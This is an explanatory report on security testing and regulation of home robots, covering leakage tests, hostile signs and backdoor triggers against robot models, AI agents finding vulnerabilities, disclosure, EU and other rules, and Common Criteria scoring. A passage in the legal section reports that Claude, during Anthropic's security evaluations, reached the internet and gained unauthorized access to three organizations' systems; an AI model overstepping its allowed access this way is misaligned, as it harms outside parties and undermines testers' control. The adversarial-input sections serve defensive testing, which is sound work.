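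*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂).

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ measure how much the recordings vary within each set, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of recordings. A large *t* means the averages differ by more than noise would explain. The usual threshold is ±4.5.

With many recordings, noise alone exceeds the threshold of 4.5 at a given moment about seven times in a million. A recording may contain 100,000 moments, so even a chip that leaks nothing would often fail somewhere. Testers commonly repeat the whole test and count only the moments that exceed the threshold both times.

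A pass doesn't prove that the chip is secure, because the result depends on how many recordings the testers made. Suppose the true averages of the two sets differ by one hundredth of the noise in a single recording. With 100,000 recordings in each set, *t* would be about 2.2 and the chip would pass easily, but with a million in each set, *t* would be about 7.1 and it would fail. The standard test also compares only averages at single moments, so it can miss an attack that combines several moments, which is how attackers defeat simple masking. It also covers only the place where the testers held the probe.

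Failing the test doesn't prove that somebody can steal the model. The difference the test detected may come from the chip loading the image, which isn't secret. The testers would have to try recovering some of the model's weights to find out.

An ordinary accelerator has no masking, so this robot will almost certainly fail the leakage test for its model. The maker may reasonably accept that if the model isn't very valuable, but should be much less willing to accept leakage from the code that handles keys.

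### Attacking the model's inputs

Last, the testers try to steer the robot with signs, speech and patches. They watch the robot's arm rather than its reply. For comparison, they also run trials with harmless signs and with no sign.

If a robot is shown 300 hostile signs and makes no forbidden movement, testers can report an attack success rate below 1% only if the trials are independent. Thirty signs, each shown ten times from nearly the same angle, are closer to 30 trials than to 300, which raises the upper bound to about 10%. Even a 1% rate would mean 200 hijackings a day if 20,000 robots each met one such sign daily.

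The more serious problem is that an attacker doesn't pick signs at random. The 3/*n* rule applies to signs drawn from the same collection as those in the test, but an attacker can improve a sign by trial and error, as Burbano and colleagues did, and use only the best one. A backdoor is an even clearer case. If one word out of 50,000 triggers it, a test of 300 random words has a 0.6% chance of including that word, but whoever planted the backdoor will use that word on the first attempt.

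So the testers have to adapt too. Oesch and colleagues say that for defences against side channels, it isn't enough to show that a naive attack fails. For signs, the maker should give the testers the model's weights and a description of its defences, and let them improve their signs within a fixed number of attempts. The testers then take the best sign to rooms and robots they haven't used before and measure how often it works. The 3/*n* rule is valid here because the sign no longer changes, but it applies only to this sign, and a better attacker might still find another.

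Some sign will probably work, so the pass mark should depend on what a hijacked robot can do. The invented robot could pass if the testers' best attack made it fetch the wrong toy, but not if the attack made it pick up a knife or exceed its speed limit near a person.

### Three robots in about seven hours

A test like this needs several kinds of specialist, and AI agents can now do part of their work. *Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era* (Mayoral-Vilches et al., March 2026) describes tests using CAI, an AI agent developed by Alias Robotics. The researchers used it to test the lawnmower and window cleaner mentioned above and a powered exoskeleton, which helps its wearer walk. They gave CAI only the name of each product at the start and reported 38 flaws.

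| Robot | Flaws | Main finding | What the researchers did not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | One credential shared by the whole fleet, with 267 mowers connected to the maker's server | They don't describe moving another owner's mower |
| Hypershell X exoskeleton | 12 | Anyone within Bluetooth range can send commands | Two flaws come only from reading the app's code; they never confirmed an error that might reverse the motors |
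| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | Anyone within Bluetooth range can control its motors, and it accepts firmware data without a signature | They sent only harmless firmware data; the leak of the air conditioner's description happened once |

The attack on the mower was simple. A debugging service left open on the local network gave root access, the robot stored the shared credential, and the maker's message server still had its default administrator password. The interface list and the firmware comparison would have revealed the open service and the shared credential.

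The researchers report that CAI took about 7 hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 for human experts, and that it was three to five times faster across the three robots. This comparison is the weakest part of the study. The times are approximate and don't come from a controlled experiment, and human operators guided the tests and stepped in when CAI reached the makers' cloud services. The researchers mention one actual test of the exoskeleton by an outside human team, which took about five hours and had similar results. They write in the abstract that the flaws would once have required months of specialized research, which is hard to reconcile with their estimate of 33 hours.

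The researchers also rated the severity of the flaws themselves, and their company has a commercial interest because it develops CAI and sells a defensive product, the Robot Immune System, whose AI-based successor the paper recommends. The window cleaner, which runs on a small Bluetooth chip, probably isn't an AI device. The open debugging service is still a real flaw, and the study is good evidence that an AI agent with a competent operator can find missing passwords and shared credentials within hours. It provides no evidence about fault injection, leakage or hostile signs, which CAI didn't test.

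Checking the findings also takes time. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues used an older Claude model to produce 984 bug reports on popular software packages. They reviewed 50 by hand and found that 56% described real bugs and 32% were worth reporting to the developers. Of the reports the model ranked highest, 86% were valid. Expert review in a later phase took about an hour per bug. At that rate, one person would need almost six months to check all 984. Newer models probably raise fewer false alarms, but a maker who receives hundreds of AI-written reports still has to check which are real.

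### Claude and the root of trust

Newer models are also getting better at finding the logic bugs that fuzzers miss. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published on 2 December, compares four ways of using Claude to find them, using 21 known bugs from four widely used pieces of software. A bug counted as found only if Claude produced an input that made the faulty and repaired versions behave differently. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the results for Claude Mythos 5.

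| Method | Found with the source code alone | Found when also told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code and testing guesses about it | 11 | 20 |
| Arguing informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and works out where they lead | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the tool |
| Fuzzing with Claude's help | 0 | 1 |

The simplest methods worked best, and stating the rule that the code should obey helped a lot. The home robot's testers therefore have another reason to write their rules down. They could give Claude the robot's firmware and the server's code, and ask it to look for ways to break each rule. The sample is small, though, and 17 of the 21 bugs come from one database program and one image library. Results also go out of date quickly. With the source code alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs and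 the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15.

Old bugs may be in a model's training data, so previously unreported flaws are stronger evidence. Claude found one in Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into processors, mainly for data centres. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that this flaw now has a patch. Claude also found a macOS flaw that gave any local user root access, and more than a hundred errors in the part of the Linux kernel that decides whether small programs are safe to run. The Linux errors probably matter more for today's robots, many of which run Linux.

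Two other entries from 2026 describe such mistakes in Caliptra. In Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), Caliptra's firmware misread a function's return value, which let an attacker bypass the check on another controller's new firmware. NVIDIA's security researchers found this flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) describes a gap between checking firmware and loading it. An attacker who already controlled software on the machine could make Caliptra use an unprotected area of memory, then alter the firmware there after the check. Caliptra would still report the original version. It is unclear whether this is the flaw that Claude found.

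A fuzzer could easily miss either mistake, because neither would necessarily crash anything. An update test with an altered file might also miss the gap between checking and loading, because in an attack on that gap the file is still genuine when it is checked. This second flaw is in Caliptra's ROM, so correcting the open-source design doesn't repair chips already made with the flaw.

Even when an update can fix a flaw, delivering the update may take longer than finding the flaw. Anthropic's researchers used an unreleased model to find an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

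### Reporting the flaws

The testing company reports to the maker that hired it, and their contract determines who learns of the results and when. An independent researcher has to decide this alone. The usual practice, coordinated disclosure, is to tell the maker privately and publish after about 90 days, or earlier if a fix is ready.

Makers often need longer, as in the Shark, Samsung and Jetson cases. Publishing before a fix exists may help attackers move a robot in somebody's home. But a maker without a deadline may do nothing, and owners who don't know about a flaw won't know to disconnect the robot. A sensible compromise is to announce the flaw at the deadline, tell owners how to protect themselves, and hold back the technical details for longer. Makers should also get less time to fix a mistake on a server than one that needs new firmware on thousands of robots.

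AI makes long deadlines harder to justify, because if one researcher's agent can find a flaw in an afternoon, someone else's can too. Published flaws are also becoming cheap to exploit. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a language-model system that recreated working attacks from public CVE entries for an average of $2.77 each. Owners therefore have less time to install a fix once it is public.

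Some makers don't accept reports of flaws. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to contact all three makers, Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". Researchers can then ask a national agency such as Spain's INCIBE to coordinate disclosure. This happened with the Vision 60, but INCIBE had to publish without a fix.

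Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose not to request CVE numbers for any of their 38 flaws. They argue that the system mainly gives researchers credentials and does little to get products repaired, and they note that in 2024 the US database left 93.4% of new entries unanalysed for months. Their complaint about the database is fair, but an owner or a hospital's purchasing department that searches the public catalogue may find nothing about these robots and conclude that they are safe.

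### Staying within the law

Laws against hacking generally depend on permission. Testing a robot you own is usually safer than testing the server, which belongs to somebody else and holds other people's data. Copyright law may still restrict bypassing the robot's software locks. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits or prosecution in other countries.

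The two-account method reduces the risk because the researcher only tries to reach their own second robot. In the exoskeleton study, however, the researchers found a password for Hypershell's support mailbox, which held an estimated 3,300 emails, and their script downloaded the 20 most recent. Doing this without the company's permission could be an offence in many countries. The download also exposed customers' messages to strangers. The researchers only needed to tell Hypershell where the password was for the company to change it.

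Written permission should name the systems it covers. The window cleaner's data went through a cloud platform run by another company, Gizwits, so permission from the robot's maker alone would not have been enough. Makers can help independent researchers by publishing an address for reports and promising not to sue anyone who follows stated rules.

AI agents need firmer limits than a written scope. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from July 2026, describes how Claude reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. An agent testing the home robot could make the same mistake by using a password stolen from the maker's server to log in to a supplier's. The testers should give the agent a copy of the cloud service on an isolated network and have a person approve any request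 before it goes to the real one.

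## What must a device prove before it can be sold?

In most countries, a maker can sell a home robot without showing anyone the results of tests like these. Some laws forbid a few bad practices, such as giving every unit the same default password. The European Union will soon require much more, but it will let most makers assess their own products.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers almost every product that contains software and can connect to another device or a network. From 11 December 2027, makers can sell such a product in the EU only if it meets the act's security requirements. They must show this through a conformity assessment, which either the maker or an outside body carries out, and then put the CE mark on the product.

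The Act treats the maker's cloud service as part of the product if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions. This matters because DJI, Shark and Unitree all made serious mistakes on their servers. The Act doesn't cover cloud services that another company designed independently, so it may be harder to apply to a robot that relies on a general-purpose platform, as HOBOT's window cleaner does.

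The requirements are short and general. The table compares some of them with flaws described earlier.

| Requirement | A flaw that would probably break it |
|---|---|
| No known exploitable vulnerabilities at the time of sale | A new G1 with firmware still open to UniPwn |
| Secure default settings | The Go1's remote access tunnel, which started by itself |
| Protection from unauthorized access | The Vision 60's control page, which had no login |
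| Protection of commands, programs and settings from unauthorized changes | The unsigned settings file on Jetson boards |
| No more data than the product needs | The G1's reports on every joint, every five minutes |
| A policy for handling reported flaws, with a contact address | Hypershell's refusal to accept reports |

Some of these are debatable. Unitree might say, for example, that it needs the joint data to detect worn motors. Most of the requirements for the product itself also depend on the maker's risk assessment, and a maker can declare one of them inapplicable if it justifies this in writing.

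How much protection a device needs against physical attacks depends on the same assessment, because the requirements don't mention voltage drops or electromagnetic probes. The maker has to consider how, where and for how long people are likely to use the product. A delivery robot that stands alone on a pavement should therefore need more protection against thieves than the same machine in a locked factory. The Act also defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an attacker could use effectively under practical conditions. A maker could reasonably argue that a laser attack with $250,000 of equipment doesn't meet this definition for a toy, but this would be harder to argue for a key that opens the whole fleet.

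The maker's duties continue after the sale. It must keep a list of the software components in the product, test its security regularly and provide free security updates. The support period must be at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Buyers must be able to see when support ends. Stanislavova (2026), in *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

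### Which products need an outside body

The Act sorts products into four groups, and the group determines who may carry out the assessment.

| Group | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Robots, robot vacuums, most drones, phones, office cameras | The maker |
| Important, class I | Home security cameras, baby monitors, connected toys that talk or film, smart speakers, processors with security functions | The maker, if it fully applies suitable official standards; otherwise an outside body |
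| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant processors | An outside body |
| Critical | Secure elements, which are small chips that guard keys | An outside body, or a European certification scheme if the European Commission requires it |

An outside body can examine the design and a sample of the product, or approve and audit the maker's whole quality system. The law firm CMS says in *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?* that the vast majority of products are in the default group.

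A product's group depends on its core functionality, meaning its main purpose. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) uses the smartphone as an example. A smartphone contains an operating system and often a password manager, which are both class I products when sold separately, but the phone generally isn't a class I product.

This rule has some odd results. Class I includes security cameras only if they protect consumers at home. Verkada's hospital cameras would apparently be in the default group, even though a break-in exposed psychiatric patients. A robot vacuum with a camera is mainly a cleaner, so its maker could assess it, but nearly the same machine sold as a home guard would probably be in class I. The talking toy Eiliko would be in class I if it legally counts as a toy. The invented home robot is a borderline case, because class I includes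 assistants that take spoken requests and control other devices in the home. If the robot only fetches things, it is probably in the default group.

Neither robots nor drones are on the lists of important and critical products, so the maker of a humanoid strong enough to injure somebody can assess its security alone. Fitness trackers are listed, in class I. The Commission can add categories, normally with at least 12 months' notice, and humanoids seem to meet one of its criteria, a significant risk to users' health or safety. Outside bodies have limited capacity, and makers that assess their own products must still meet every requirement, but UniPwn is a good reason to want an outside assessment.

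Processors are in class I if they provide functions such as secure boot or a trusted execution environment to protect other products. A chip like the one on a Jetson board would probably qualify when sold separately. Putting it into a robot doesn't move the robot into class I, though the maker must check that the components don't make the robot insecure. The Commission sorts tamper-resistant chips and secure elements into the groups using levels from Common Criteria, an international scheme for security evaluation.

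The Act leaves out most road vehicles, medical devices, aircraft with an aviation certificate, and products made exclusively for defence. Most consumer drones don't need an aviation certificate, so the Act covers them. It may also cover a robot dog like the Vision 60, since both security teams and armed forces use it.

### Twenty-four hours to report an attack

One part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, a maker has had to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting in its products, and any severe security incident. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a page on these duties, gives the deadlines:

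1. Within 24 hours of learning about the problem, the maker sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours, it sends a full notice. For an exploited flaw, this describes the flaw in general terms and explains what users can do.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For an incident, the deadline is one month after the full notice.

Makers send the reports through a single website to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must also inform affected users. These duties cover products sold before the law took effect, although Stanislavova notes that makers needn't report exploitation they knew about before 11 September.

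A flaw counts as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used it without the owner's permission. UniPwn and the Shark flaw would probably not have met this test, because only researchers are known to have used them. The Ecovacs attacks of 2024 would probably trigger a report today. The reporting deadlines start only when the maker finds out, so a company that keeps poor logs may have less to report than a careful one. From December 2027, products must record relevant security events, unless the user opts out.

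The other duties apply to units that reach the EU market from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer can't avoid them by continuing to make an old model. But a robot bought in 2026 is normally exempt unless somebody substantially modifies it, so millions of older devices may remain in use without the new protections.

### Standards that are still in progress

"Secure by default" is too vague for a tester to check, so European standards bodies are turning the requirements into more detailed rules. The first two parts of the new series, EN 40000-1-1 and EN 40000-1-2, came out on 18 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, more than 30 standards are in preparation.

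EN 40000-1-1 defines terms, and EN 40000-1-2 sets out general principles for managing security from a product's design to its disposal. CEN/CENELEC's 2025 draft, *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*, excluded anything specific to a product category. A robot maker can use it to organize the work, but it doesn't specify details such as how long to fuzz a Bluetooth parser.

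More specific standards should follow. One in preparation covers vulnerability handling. Another contains general security controls and builds on EN 18031, a standard for radio equipment, according to Compliance & Risks, a company that advises manufacturers. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) lists draft standards for products including operating systems, boot managers, home security systems and toys. None of the 17 is specifically about robots or drones. ETSI, a European standards body, expected to finish them by December 2026.

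A published standard gains legal force only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. A robot maker in the default group can assess its own product without a harmonised standard, but a home camera maker would have to pay an outside body to assess its product. EU countries are supposed to have enough of these bodies by 11 December 2026, a year before manufacturers will need them. If both the standards and the bodies are late, some camera and toy makers may have to delay their products.

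### The radio rules that already apply

Since 1 August 2025, EU law has required internet-connected devices with a radio to protect personal data and not harm the network. Those that can transfer money must also protect against fraud. The privacy rule also covers toys, childcare equipment and wearable devices with a radio that process personal data, even if they aren't connected to the internet.

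The harmonised standard EN 18031 has one part for each of these three goals. The home robot would need the first two, and also the third if it could pay for deliveries. For each requirement, the tester follows a decision tree to determine whether the robot needs the protection, whether it has it, and whether the protection is good enough. The tester first reads the maker's documents, then checks whether they are complete and whether the robot behaves as they describe.

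A maker that applies EN 18031 in full can assess its own product, with some exceptions. For instance, if the owner can choose not to set a password, meeting the standard doesn't give a presumption of conformity, and the maker must have an outside body assess the product. The Commission added a similar restriction for toys because it wanted parents to control access.

UniPwn became public seven weeks after these rules took effect. EN 18031 requires preinstalled secret keys to be practically unique to each device, and a robot that shares its Bluetooth keys with the whole fleet seems unlikely to meet that requirement. Robots sold before August 2025 didn't have to meet the rules, and makers can comply by methods other than the standard. Still, any affected robot that reached the EU market after that date would show that a self-declared CE mark may prove little about security. The Cyber Resilience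 Act should eventually replace these rules, but it keeps self-assessment for robots.

### From a legal requirement to a verdict

The rule against shared default passwords shows how a legal requirement can become a test. The Cyber Resilience Act requires secure default settings and suitable protection from unauthorized access, but its requirements don't mention passwords. ETSI's EN 303 645, a widely used baseline for consumer devices, specifically prohibits shared default passwords, and its companion, TS 103 701, describes how to test each rule in the baseline. Neither document gives a presumption of conformity with the Act.

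1. **The rule.** Once a device has left its factory state, every password must be unique to that device or chosen by the user. If the maker installs unique passwords, it must generate them in a way that makes automated guessing difficult.
2. **The maker's statement.** The maker lists every way to log in to the device and explains how it generates the passwords.
3. **The check on paper.** The tester looks for any password on this list that breaks the rule.
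4. **The check on the device.** The tester confirms that the device works as described, and searches for logins that the maker left out, for example on its network interfaces.
5. **The verdict.** The device passes only if both checks succeed. One shared password is enough to fail it.

Suppose each home robot has a unique eight-digit password printed under its battery, but the maker copied the passwords from serial numbers that run in sequence. A random eight-digit password has 100 million possible values, so trying them all at one per second would take more than three years. With 20,000 robots numbered in sequence, an attacker needs at most 20,000 guesses, which would take less than six hours. The robot therefore fails the second half of the rule, even though its unique password satisfies the first.

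This test would not necessarily catch UniPwn, because the shared secrets were encryption keys, not passwords. A separate provision in EN 303 645 forbids secrets built into the device's software, and a tester has to check that too. A test that covers only passwords could also miss the debugging service on the Hookii lawnmower.

### Britain, Singapore and the United States

A British law in force since 29 April 2024 gives makers of consumer devices three main duties. They must not use shared or easily guessed default passwords, and they must publish a contact for reporting security problems and say how long they will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum for this period. It also excludes cryptographic keys from its definition of a password, so shared Bluetooth keys like Unitree's would not break the password rule. Makers declare their own compliance, and no outside test is required.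 The law is cheap to follow and probably removes some of the worst products, but a buyer can't tell from a maker's compliance whether its server checks who owns a robot.

Singapore's cybersecurity label gives buyers more information because its four levels distinguish a maker's own declaration from an outside test. The label is voluntary except for home Wi-Fi routers. At the first two levels, the maker declares that it meets basic requirements and follows a secure development process. The third level adds a laboratory's analysis of the software, and at the fourth, testers try to break in. Finland, Germany and South Korea recognize the label to varying degrees, which saves makers from repeating some of the work.

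The United States has no general federal law of this kind, although California has required reasonable security features in connected devices since 2020. The main federal effort is the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for consumer wireless products. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, set out the label's framework in March 2024. Accredited laboratories are to test products, and private administrators to decide which may carry the label.

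The programme has had trouble starting. *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces 20-Business Day Filing Window* (FCC, 2026) reports that the lead administrator, UL Solutions, withdrew on 19 December 2025. Another administrator had left in August. The notice also says that administrators can't approve any product until they have accreditation for the programme, and the FCC had not yet published the exact scope. On 13 April 2026, the FCC named the non-profit ioXt Alliance as a replacement in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026). At that point, FCC staff were still reviewing UL's recommendations and had not yet asked for public comments.

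So no product could have carried the mark in April 2026, more than two years after the FCC created the programme. Buyers are unlikely to have seen it on a robot since then, because several steps remained. Once the mark is available, a product without it won't necessarily be unsafe, since the maker may not have applied.

### Cars, medical devices and machines

Cars have stricter rules. Under UN regulation R155, which the EU and many countries outside it apply, a carmaker first needs a certificate for the way it manages security across the company. It then needs approval for each type of vehicle, and the approval authority or its technical service tests some of the protections. In the EU, this has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulated sensors and unauthorized hardware, so it covers physical attacks. However, the carmaker assesses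 which risks matter and does much of the testing itself.

In the United States, the makers of connected medical devices must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of software components. They must also show reasonable assurance that the device is secure. Since October 2023, the FDA has been able to reject applications that lack this information. It reviews the evidence before the device goes on sale but normally doesn't run its own attacks on the device. A surgical robot therefore gets much more outside scrutiny than a household robot with a similar arm.

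The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, adds security to the safety rules for robots and other machines. Control systems will have to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Makers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess certain safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour. The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has included security since its 2025 revision, but only where an attack could affect safety, so it would not cover an attacker who secretly watches through a robot's camera. The EU AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to be secure.

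### Excluding makers by country

A government can also decide that some products are too risky to sell, whatever their test results. In December 2025 the FCC added new foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. New models on this list can't get the radio approval they need for sale in the United States. Models approved earlier can remain on sale, and owners can keep flying them. The FCC has since made some exceptions, including for drones that the Pentagon has vetted.

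The best argument for exclusion is that a test covers the product as it is on the day of the test, and the maker can change it later. A drone could pass every test and then receive a harmful update with a valid signature, perhaps because the maker's government ordered it. Videostrong, the maker behind the XCPE botnet, got past Google's tests in much the same way.

Critics can answer that a maker's country is a poor guide to the quality of its products. Verkada and SharkNinja are both American, so a US origin rule would not have prevented either company's failure. A domestic drone may also contain foreign software or have a key that works on the whole fleet. Exclusion reduces competition and can leave police forces, farmers and rescue teams with fewer or more expensive drones. It also gives an excluded company little reason to fix its security, and governments may use it to protect local industry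 in the name of safety.

The two approaches address different risks. Excluding a maker makes the most sense where a hostile update could do great harm and buyers can afford an alternative. Drones that fly over military bases are an example of products where the harm could be great. Exclusion doesn't replace testing, because the remaining products can still have the ordinary flaws that criminals exploit.

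Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, member countries can't add their own technical security requirements for selling a product that complies, but they may restrict suppliers for non-technical reasons if they respect other EU law. Anyone buying a product for their own purposes can also set stricter conditions. For example, a hospital could refuse to buy a robot unless the hospital can approve each update before it is installed and block the maker's remote access. Those conditions would reduce the risk from the maker without banning every robot from one country.

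### The schemes compared

"Outside body" in the table includes laboratories and public authorities. The last column gives what the rules require, but a tester may do more.

| Scheme | Products | Who tests or assesses | Physical attacks in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, fully from December 2027 | Most connected products sold in the EU | Usually the maker; an outside body for some | Depends on the maker's risk assessment; yes for tamper-resistant chips |
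| EU radio rules with EN 18031 | Internet-connected radio equipment, and some toys, childcare products and wearables | The maker, or an outside body if it doesn't fully apply the standard | Mostly no |
| EN 303 645 with TS 103 701 | Consumer connected devices | The maker or a laboratory | A few, such as open debugging ports |
| British product security law | Consumer connected devices | The maker | No |
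| Singapore's label | Mainly consumer smart devices | The maker at levels 1 and 2; a laboratory as well at levels 3 and 4 | Limited at most |
| U.S. Cyber Trust Mark | Consumer wireless products | A laboratory, then an administrator | Depends on test procedures that were unfinished in April 2026 |
| UN R155 | Cars, vans, lorries and buses | The maker and an outside body | Yes |
| US medical device rules | Medical devices with software that can connect | The maker; the FDA reviews the evidence | Depends on the device's risks |
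| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Machines, including robots | Usually the maker; an outside body for some | Only if they could make the machine dangerous |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | The maker or the company that installs the robot | Only if they affect safety |
| US exclusion of foreign drones | New foreign-made drones and critical components | Nobody, apart from exceptions such as the Pentagon's vetting | Not applicable |

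## How are chips and secure components evaluated?

A robot maker can't easily check a chip company's promises about the processor it buys. It doesn't have the circuit plans, and few robotics companies own an electromagnetic probe. Chip companies therefore pay independent laboratories to attack their products, and advertise the resulting certificates. A certificate can be good evidence, but it often covers a much smaller part of the chip than the buyer assumes.

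### From a security target to a certificate

The main international system is Common Criteria, and its EU version is EUCC. At the start of March 2026, EUCC replaced the EU countries' national schemes for new certificates, according to atsec's *One year of EUCC*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out the procedure, which works roughly as follows.

1. The maker writes a security target. This document describes the product's intended use, the threats it should withstand and the functions that protect it. It also draws a boundary around the part that the laboratory will examine.
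2. The maker chooses how strong an attacker the product must resist, and justifies the choice by the risks of the intended use.
3. An accredited laboratory studies the design and attacks the product.
4. A separate certification body reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue a certificate, which is valid for at most five years.

Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, EUCC never lets makers assess their own products. The laboratory's effort is limited, though. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) suggests about three person-months of attack tests for a new chip at the highest level. If an attack would take longer, the evaluators estimate the remaining time from their measurements.

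The certificate applies to a particular version. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) classifies a change that removes an exploitable flaw as major and requires a new evaluation. A robot maker should still install the fix promptly, even though the fixed version may not be certified yet.

Most certificates display an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7, which mainly reflects how thoroughly the laboratory examined the design, documents and development process. The vulnerability analysis level (AVA_VAN), from 1 to 5, is a better guide to resistance against hijacking.

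| Level | How the laboratory looks for weaknesses | Attacker the product must resist | EUCC label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Searches public sources | Basic | Substantial |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Also analyses the product, without a fixed plan | Basic | Substantial |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Concentrates on suspicious areas; also searches research papers | Enhanced-basic | High |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Works through all the evidence by a planned method | Moderate | High |
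| AVA_VAN.5 | The same, against a stronger attacker | High | High |

The "substantial" assurance level is weaker than its name suggests. FMV, a Swedish defence agency that also certifies products, explains that an evaluation at AVA_VAN.2 would not consider attacks that need a moderate attack potential or more.

Products can normally be certified at AVA_VAN.4 or 5 only if Europe has an agreed test method for their type. The two main types are smart cards and similar chips, and devices with a protective enclosure, such as payment terminals. A complete home robot would need a special exception, so the chip that protects its keys can be certified at a much higher level than the robot.

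### Scoring an attack

When an attack succeeds, the laboratory must decide whether the chosen attacker could have carried it out. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) does this by adding up points for five factors, and the total is the attack potential.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
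| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none: the attack doesn't count |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Knowledge is restricted if a company shares it under a confidentiality agreement, and critical if only a few of its staff have it. Access is easy if the attacker needs less than a day with the product and fewer than ten samples.

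A high score is good for the maker, because it means that the attack is hard.

| Score of a working attack | Levels the product can still meet | Levels it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | None | 1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | 1 and 2 | 3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | 1 to 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | 1 to 4 | 5 |
| 25 or more | 1 to 5 | None |

One successful attack with too low a score is enough to fail the whole product.

### The Jetson flaw

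The start-up flaw that ONEKEY found on NVIDIA's Jetson boards is a simple case. The points below are estimates and assume that the security target includes protection against someone with physical access to the board.

- **Elapsed time: 1.** Kaiser gives the same date for finding the flaw and for the first successful attack, so a week in total is plausible.
- **Expertise: 3.** The attacker has to understand Linux start-up scripts but doesn't need to invent a new technique.
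- **Knowledge: 0.** The script is on the board, and NVIDIA publishes the format of the settings file.
- **Window of opportunity: 1.** The attacker needs one board for less than a day.
- **Equipment: 0.** An ordinary computer and a cable are enough.

The total is 5, so the board would fail at every level. Rating the attacker as an expert would raise the score to 8, and the board would still fail at every level. However, Kaiser doesn't say how long ONEKEY's audit had been running before it found the flaw. An evaluator who counted a month of expert work would get 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 11, and the board would pass at AVA_VAN.1 and 2.

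The security target can matter more than any of these points. If it says the board will always be in a locked, guarded room, evaluators can treat the attack as infeasible. That might be reasonable for a factory controller but not for a delivery robot.

### Stealing weights with a probe

The BarraCUDA attack, which extracts model weights from a Jetson board's electromagnetic emissions, is much harder to score. The table gives two defensible estimates for an attacker who has bought the robot.

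| Factor | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two months: 7 | Four months: 13 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 28 |

With 17 points, the product fails at AVA_VAN.4 and 5. With 28, it passes at every level, even though the attack is the same.

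The largest difference is in time. On the Orin Nano, Horvath and colleagues needed only a day to collect recordings and another to align them, but an evaluator must estimate how long the complete model would take. Using hundreds of computers to save time would add no points for equipment, because the method classes a network of that size as specialised, like the probe.

The evaluators could also disagree about expertise. The attack requires analysing both emissions and NVIDIA's compiled code, and one person may or may not be an expert in both. Their rating for knowledge depends on the model, because the attacker has to know its architecture, which is public for many open models but may be confidential for a robot maker's own design.

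According to the official method, its values "are not mathematically proven", and evaluators can choose numbers between those in the table. Under ENISA's rules for smart cards, the laboratory has to justify the points it assigns, the maker can challenge them, and the certification body decides if they can't agree. This makes the scores more consistent, but also lets the maker argue for raising a failing score.

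### A different table for smart cards

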